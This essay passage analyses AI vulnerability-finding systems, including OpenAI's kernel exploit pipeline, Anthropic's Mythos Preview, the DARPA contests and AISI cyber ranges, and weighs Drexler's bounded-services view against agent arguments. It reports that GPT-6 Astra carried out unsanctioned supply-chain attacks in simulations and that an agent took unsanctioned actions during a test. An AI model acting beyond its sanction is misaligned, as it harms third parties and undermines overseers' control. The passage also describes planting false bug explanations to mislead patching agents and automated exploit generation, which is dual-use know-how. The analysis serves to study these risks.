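OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) reports a much larger result from one run of an automated system on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The system looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting Axios, identifies the system's model as GPT-6 Cyber.

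The work went through five stages, which Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, outlines.

| Stage | What the system did | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for parts worth auditing | A list of targets |
| Analysis | Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic | Suspected flaws |
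| Validation | The system tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced flaws |
| Exploitability assessment | Exploit agents tried to take control of a kernel with modern defences | 948 flaws with working exploits |
| Patching | The system drafted repairs | Candidate patches for the 948 flaws |

A working exploit is much stronger evidence than the crashes that earned points in AIxCC. It is closer to the Type 1 proofs of 2016, because a program can check whether the attacker gained control of the machine. The system reproduced another 776 flaws but produced no exploits for them. Some of those flaws may be harmless, but a better attacker might be able to exploit others.

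It is less clear how many of the patches were correct. The system only drafted fixes, although Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws. According to the Axios report, people reviewed the findings before sending vulnerabilities and proposed patches to the kernel's maintainers, and OpenAI says the maintainers were moving quickly. If the drafts were wrong as often as the best agents' plausible patches in Team Atlanta's test, about 190 of the 948 would have been wrong. The true number could be much higher or lower, since GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model and the kernel is difficult code.

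Despite the newer model, the overall design resembles RoboDuck's sequence of stages more than Anthropic's one-paragraph prompt. OpenAI calls its own system a pipeline.

### Free agents in fixed stages

The five questions separate what these systems left to the model from what people decided beforehand. The last column describes the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models carry out complete attacks.

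| | Mythos Preview searching a project | OpenAI's kernel system | A model attacking a simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | People; the model's ratings decide which files come first | People; scout agents choose the targets | People, who specify the final goal |
| What chooses the next step? | The model, within one file's investigation | Models within a stage, and a fixed order between stages | The model |
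| Which actions are possible? | Read, change, run and debug the program in a sealed container | Read code, test flaws and exploits in virtual machines, draft patches | Explore the network and attack the machines on it |
| How long do plans and memory last? | One investigation, which leaves a report | One task, whose results go to the next stage | The whole attack |
| What ends the work? | The model's own judgement, followed by a second opinion | The result of each stage's test | Reaching the goal, or a limit on model use |

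Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems combined open-ended agents with bounded pipelines, as the AIxCC finalists did, but their agents had more freedom and did more of the work than those in most finalists' systems. For example, OpenAI's scout agents chose where to look in a codebase of millions of lines, without a harness to mark out the part worth testing. But a scout could not decide to stop auditing Linux and examine something else, and an exploit agent could not send its work directly to a maintainer.

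### Is it the model or the framework?

Comparing Mythos Preview with Atlantis or Buttercup can't show whether giving the agent more freedom helped, because the models changed too. A fairer test would keep the model the same and change only the code around it.

Team Atlanta's 2026 patching test partly does this. The team combined four coding agents with five models, using default settings and no special security instructions. Each agent had three attempts per flaw and received the error message whenever a patch failed to build, pass the tests or stop the crash. One of the agents, GitHub's Copilot, can run models from several companies, so Team Atlanta could compare it with each company's own agent running the same model.

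Agents made by the models' own developers had no clear advantage. Copilot did better than Claude Code when both ran Claude Opus 4.6, and better than OpenAI's Codex when both ran GPT-5.3 Codex. The differences between agents were typically only a few patches. Changing the model had a larger effect, especially moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The weakest combination patched about 36 of the 63 flaws correctly, about nine fewer than the best.

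This is good evidence that the choice among coding agents matters less than the choice of model. It is of little use for judging fixed pipelines because all four frameworks let the model explore the code freely. Team Atlanta also ran each combination only once, to keep the manual review manageable, so a gap of two or three patches could be luck.

Two earlier experiments come closer to comparing fixed pipelines with open-ended agents. In one, Claude Code correctly patched only two more flaws than the much simpler MultiRetrieval when both used the same model. In the bug-finding test by Luo and colleagues, also with a shared model, Claude Code reproduced seven more known flaws than Atlantis, the pipeline that won in 2025, and one fewer than Code-Augur. But each system had only 12 processor cores, and Team Atlanta had designed Atlantis for thousands.

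The Code-Augur experiment shows that a general agent can do as well as specialised systems on a small computer, but not which would do better with a large budget. A cleaner experiment would also use unpublished flaws, since a model might remember known ones, and would run each design several times at the same cost.

### Do strong models still need all the other code?

Anthropic's results support the view that better models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. (A scaffold is the code around a model that gives it instructions, tools and feedback.) Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier bug-hunting work, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain the improvement. They also report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI also reports that stronger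 models find more vulnerabilities.

When Brown's team designed Buttercup, they thought finding, proving and fixing every flaw in a program was too much to ask of a model. Less than a year after the final, Mythos Preview was finding and proving flaws within a single investigation. Much of the engineering in the AIxCC systems made up for weaknesses that are less severe in newer models, such as getting lost in a large codebase.

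However, improving the model while keeping the scaffold fixed shows only that the model matters. A better scaffold might have helped Mythos Preview too. Even Anthropic's simple setup depends on several things outside the agent, some of which contribute a lot to its results.

The sanitizer is probably the most important of these. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer, separates real errors from imagined ones. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. A flaw that lets the wrong person log in causes no memory error, so an agent that reports such a flaw needs some other check. The figures for memory errors therefore don't show how many false reports the same model would produce for flaws of that kind.

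Dividing up the files also matters because, as Carlini and colleagues note, many copies of the agent might otherwise find the same bug hundreds of times. Codename MDASH's thousands of raw findings also needed duplicate removal and human checks before maintainers received anything.

Some security teams still build longer pipelines around strong models. In the Patch the Planet project, Trail of Bits built a system that reads old vulnerability reports, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and searches other code for it. According to OpenAI, specialised agents then judge the candidates, the pipeline removes duplicates and likely false alarms, and engineers confirm the strongest cases by hand. Netskope, which sells security software, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* reports that the model worked best on a narrow part of a system,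 for example when rebuilding a harness or deciding whether a crash matched the suspected cause. Netskope also found that the model was good at abandoning routes that looked promising but led nowhere. These findings come from the company's own experience rather than a controlled test.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate searching for flaws from checking them. Models have taken over much of the search. FuzzingBrain's new version, for instance, found almost as many flaws without its background fuzzer. Models have not taken over checking to the same extent. Anthropic still runs the program with a sanitizer, OpenAI reproduces each flaw in a virtual machine, and both have people review at least some of the results. So open-ended agents have largely overtaken fixed methods of looking for flaws, but the most productive systems of 2026 still run those agents within a fixed sequence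 of steps.

This arrangement is weakest at patching, which has no check as good as a sanitizer. Google introduced a patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. Popa and Flynn (2025) explain in *Introducing CodeMender* that people alone will struggle to keep up as AI finds more flaws. An open-ended agent can write patches faster, but giving it more freedom would not fix the errors that reviewers found in Claude Code's patches or the worse results in the FLAWED study.

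### What the searches cost

| Search | Reported cost | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AIxCC finalists, 2025 | About $359,000 | About 430 accurate submissions |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| OpenAI's system on Linux | About $1.2 million | 948 flaws with exploits and draft patches |

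Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts OpenAI's cost at about $1,280 per exploited flaw. Counting all 1,724 reproduced flaws would lower it to about $700. These figures include searches that found nothing, but they cover only model usage, not the work of the people who reviewed the findings or the maintainers who received them.

The AIxCC final cost about $830 per accurate submission, but several submissions could concern the same flaw, and proving a flaw required only a crash. OpenAI's $1,280 covered a distinct flaw in the Linux kernel, an exploit that took control of the machine, and a draft repair, so the price of comparable work has probably fallen considerably.

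The cost of a single success can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand, and Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A defender who wanted to find that flaw therefore had to pay for the whole search.

### Attacks without a pipeline

Vulnerability research divides fairly naturally into stages, because people want proof of a flaw before they patch it. The steps for breaking into a company's network are harder to plan in advance. An attacker might find a password on one computer that opens a second, and only then learn that a third exists.

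The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on this kind of task in cyber ranges, which are networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities built by its experts. A model has to carry out the whole attack, from first access to the final goal. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten.

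The designers of The Last Ones arranged its vulnerabilities in a sequence that led to the goal, but AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the range's hardened network in every run they completed, and that they did original security research to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

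Some conditions favoured the models. They ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder long before the end of the attack. Even so, these results are the clearest evidence that models can now choose their own steps through a long technical task and reach the goal, because they had no programmed sequence to follow.

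*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found a large but less complete improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 63% of easy ones, up from 14%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, which a pipeline might organise. It can also meet the definition by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal", which describes an open-ended agent.

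Letting models choose their own steps also gave them more opportunities to take actions nobody had asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install, so it can affect people outside the original target. AISI also reported an incident in which an agent took unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's routine cyber tests.

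## Can defence be left to bounded services?

An agent that takes actions nobody asked for is poorly suited to defending a hospital network, so it matters whether defenders need such an agent. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get everything they want from advanced AI, including security, without building open-ended agents.

### Intelligence as a set of services

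Drexler argues that people value AI for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Each job is a service, which typically delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. He is arguing against a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. A translation system may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it outputs the text, and trying to gain power or preserve itself would only make it worse at translating.

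Developing new services is also a service, so a collection that includes it could eventually cover every task an AGI agent could do. Drexler calls such a collection comprehensive AI services. If it existed, people would have little practical reason to build the riskier AGI agent.

Drexler also suggests that, before dangerous agents exist, AI services could run exercises in which a simulated attacker (the red team) tries to beat a simulated defender (the blue team). People could then install the defences that survived, backed by far more computing power than any attacker has. He adds that some operating systems, such as seL4, already have mathematical proofs of security, and he calls such guarantees "unhackable". That word is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down and depends on assumptions about the hardware.

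In this scheme, people keep control of strategy. Drexler expects competition to push quick, tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, onto machines. But strategic decisions are slower, and a system that could make them very well could instead give people excellent options to choose from.

Drexler's services are a broader category than bounded pipelines, because a service needs limits on its task, resources and time but not a fixed order of steps. The RoboDuck agent that proved the FreeRDP overflow chose its own steps but was still a service in Drexler's sense. Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents as services and says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This breadth makes the position more plausible, but it is also harder to say what evidence would count against it.

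### Why tools might turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues against building only "tool AIs", which give answers and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Drexler's services can act without human approval, so the two positions conflict only partly, but Branwen's arguments also apply to many services.

One argument is economic. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

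1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is one half, no AI can more than double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Branwen's example is a trading firm that would lose to faster rivals if people had to approve its trades.

The other argument is that agents are better even at a tool's own job, because they can choose what to examine, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Suppose a program crashes on names above some length between 1 and 1,000 bytes. Finding the exact limit by testing random lengths would usually take hundreds of runs, but a tester who chooses each length based on the last result can halve the range every time and needs about ten. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

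The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Halving a range takes about ten lines of ordinary code, and AFL uses earlier runs to choose what to mutate next. A bounded pipeline can therefore get much of the benefit of reacting to results. An agent has the advantage only when programmers can't specify a sensible reaction in advance.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the theory with Drexler several times, is sceptical for a different reason. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining them for unfamiliar tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and a service with that understanding might start using the others to pursue its own goals. Drexler replies that coordination can also be a service.

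### Testing the arguments on cyber reasoning systems

These arguments are mostly about much more capable AI, so no contest between bug-finding machines can settle them. But they lead to different predictions about cyber reasoning systems.

If Drexler is right, systems made of bounded tasks should do well wherever people can define the task and check the result. The evidence so far supports him. Such systems have done well at finding and proving memory errors, from the 2016 systems, which ran fixed code, to OpenAI's staged search of the Linux kernel. They have done worse at patching, where the checks are weaker, but giving the model more freedom wouldn't strengthen those checks.

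However, DARPA made the test easier for bounded designs by choosing the targets, defining success, setting the deadlines and, in AIxCC, supplying the harnesses. The results show that bounded services can do a lot once people have set the boundaries. The results are much weaker evidence that services could set those boundaries themselves, which Drexler's theory eventually requires.

If Branwen's arguments are right, competition will push designers towards agents, and designs did move that way. No 2016 finalist had a component that could devise its own investigation, every 2025 finalist had at least one, and the agents of 2026 had even more freedom. Competition may not be the main cause, since language models capable of this work didn't exist in 2016. But the teams in AIxCC could have used models only to write seeds, and all of them used models for more than that.

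The contests can't test the prediction that people will drop out, because the rules had already excluded them. Outside the contests, people have stayed where their judgement still improves the result. That can change, as Branwen describes in chess. People once improved on a computer's play by choosing among its suggested moves, but by around 2007 their mistakes, even misclicks, were increasingly deciding games. Judging how serious a flaw is may be approaching the point where people no longer improve the result, since specialists nearly always agreed closely with Mythos Preview's ratings. Patch review is nowhere near that point, because at least a fifth of plausible patches are still wrong.

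Ngo's dilemma raises the question of whether agency comes from the whole system or from its parts. In every AIxCC finalist it came from the parts, which ordinary code combined. That counts against the idea that combining services always requires a goal-directed overseer. But programmers wrote that code for one contest with known rules, while Ngo was concerned with arbitrary new tasks.

The code often failed when a project differed from what the code's programmers expected. Zhang and colleagues found that the PDFBox challenges included their own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the version some systems had installed. A challenge based on libavif broke other systems because it started its fuzzers in a non-standard way. A human engineer could probably have fixed either problem quickly. These failures fit Ngo's claim that combining limited components is hard, though a bounded repair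 service might also have handled them. The unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute observed fit the other half of the dilemma, that powerful components are hard to make safe.

Drexler also warns that services might develop agent-like behaviour through their interactions, even if none has it alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes for the AIxCC failures, such as full disks and faulty submission code. That is only slightly reassuring, because the systems ran for six days on fixed tasks and had little opportunity to develop agent-like behaviour.

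### What the contests left out

Finding and repairing flaws is only part of defence. Neither contest required a machine to find an intruder already inside a network, and both left out much of what happens after somebody writes a patch.

| Task | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to an intruder | Machines could filter traffic and replace programs | Not included |
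| Installing a patch on a running system | One round offline, followed by automatic tests | Not included |
| Dealing with a deceptive opponent | Rivals used decoy flaws, back doors and traps for analysis tools | No opponent; five of the 13 warnings were false |
| Working without a harness | Every program took its input over a connection, so none was needed | Five challenges, none of them scored |

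The CGC was a partial exception, because its rival machines could attack one another's patches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could allow this again.

Even so, the rivalry was narrow. People had devised the decoys and back doors before the final, and the machines only deployed them. DARPA also started a fresh copy of the program for each connection, so an attacker could not keep control of it from one connection to the next. On a real network, an intruder can steal a password, wait for months and delete the records that would reveal the break-in. A defender has to decide whether the intruder has really gone, and cannot tell that from a crash or sanitizer report.

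In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) separates attacks that depend mainly on vulnerability from those that depend on deception. Worms and ransomware gangs rely on flaws that many computers share. Spies looking for particular information in a well-defended network rely more on staying hidden. A CRS deals only with vulnerability. Healey expects vulnerability to be the bigger problem in the near term, so these systems are useful, but they would do little to stop a patient spy with a stolen password.

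Healey's experience with the SQL Slammer worm shows that a live attack can require decisions the CGC did not test, such as whether to disconnect from the internet. Slammer scanned more than 90% of the internet within ten minutes of its release in January 2003. Healey was then on the security team of an investment bank, which disconnected itself from the internet for a week while it patched the flaw that Slammer exploited. The CGC tested whether a machine could find, exploit and patch a copy of that flaw.

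Drexler would probably call the bank's choice strategic and leave it to people. But people can't meet and decide in time to stop a worm that spreads in ten minutes. Drexler's solution is for people to approve in advance a plan that includes very fast responses. The bank could, for example, authorise a program to disconnect certain servers whenever their traffic passed a set level. That program would be a bounded service, but it would also let an attacker make the bank disconnect its own servers by imitating a worm. Neither contest tested anything like this.

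Language models may be easier to deceive than older tools because they read comments and documentation as well as code. An attacker could plant a false explanation of a bug in a public discussion where a patching agent might read it. In 1Password's disputed study, wrong information in the prompt roughly halved the share of clean fixes, even though the errors did not come from an attacker who could adapt to the model.

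Excluding targets without harnesses matters less than it did in 2025, since OpenAI's scout agents found their own places to search in the Linux kernel. But Linux's source code is public, and anyone can run the kernel in a virtual machine. Healey lists industrial controls, medical devices, old hospital hardware and satellites among the systems that ordinary defences often don't cover. Their owners may have neither the source code nor a spare machine to test on. The CGC was more realistic than the AI Cyber Challenge in this respect, because it used compiled programs.

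### Bounded is not the same as harmless

Brumley describes an early success in which Mayhem analysed iwconfig, a Linux program for setting up wireless connections, and produced an input that opened a command line with full control of the computer. Mayhem was about as bounded as a bug-finder can be, since it followed its programmed steps and stopped, yet it produced a working break-in tool.

When a pipeline proves a flaw by exploiting it, the exploit shows a maintainer that the flaw is real but also gives an attacker a way in. Brumley wanted a world where anyone could check software for flaws, without being its developer or having its source code. That would help attackers too, especially at $21 per exploit.

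AIxCC reduced the danger by accepting crashes as proof of a flaw, but a crash is a good starting point for an exploit. A patch is too, because comparing the program before and after the patch shows where the flaw was. Healey cites an Anthropic result in which Mythos Preview used known flaws to produce eight distinct exploits within a few hours, for well under $20,000.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt CRS designs to generate exploits automatically, or use the contest's zero-day proofs before users install the patches. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) groups AIxCC with other events of the same summer. The AI company XBOW topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where people report flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. Criminals were also using AI to hack by then.

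Drexler accepts most of this. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI services as neutral in their possible uses and warns that they could strengthen people who want to do harm. Limits on a service's task and running time reduce the risk that it will do something its operator didn't intend, but they don't help when the operator intends the harm.

Most safeguards against a malicious operator are therefore outside the program. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and developers, and the AIxCC organisers reported zero-days privately to maintainers. Restricting access works only while nobody else has an equally capable system, and the code of all seven AIxCC finalists is public.

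### Does early patching favour the defender?

Zhang and colleagues reply that a CRS repairs flaws as well as finding them, so it helps defenders fix software before attackers can exploit it. The case is strongest for new code, which AIxCC's delta scans represented, because maintainers can often search it before outsiders can. If a maintainer finds a flaw in a change before accepting it, users don't have to install a fix and attackers have no released version to exploit.

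For software already in use, the advantage depends on speed. Healey reports that five years ago about ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack using it, and that the gap is now three hours. Organisations take 243 days on average to patch. By these figures, a typical organisation used to finish patching about two months before the first attack and is now exposed for roughly eight months.

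That comparison is rough, because many flaws are never exploited and an average can hide a quick response to the most dangerous ones. The US deputy health secretary's figures also varied widely, but even the shortest, 60 days, is 480 times as long as three hours, so the conclusion holds whichever figure is right.

The AIxCC systems already wrote patches in under an hour on average, so most of the delay in fixing a flaw comes after the patch is written. Branwen's economic argument implies that the pressure to automate should now fall on reviewing and installing patches. People have kept control of these steps, and the contests provide the least evidence about them.

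Installing patches automatically may not require an open-ended agent. A fixed program could install a patch on a few computers, watch for failures and restore the old version if it saw any. Mechanical Phish had a simple rule of this kind. In a contest, teams lost points for a bad patch, but on a hospital's medication system a bad patch could hurt someone before the program reversed it. Some bad patches cause no visible failure, so the program would leave them in place.

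The order in which services improve also matters. A machine can confirm an exploit by running it, so exploit-writing can improve quickly with little human help. A patch may need engineers, operators and managers to agree that it is safe, so Healey expects patching to remain harder than finding flaws. A period when attack services are ahead of repair services would be dangerous even if every service stayed within its bounds.

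Healey thinks defenders may eventually gain the advantage, once AI has found the flaws in old software and people have fixed or replaced it. Until then, AI will mainly benefit the few organisations with large security budgets and those that can rely on a big AI company or platform for protection. But that reliance is risky. In 2026 the US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A hospital whose defence ran on one of them could have lost that protection until the shutdown ended, even if the service had never exceeded its task.
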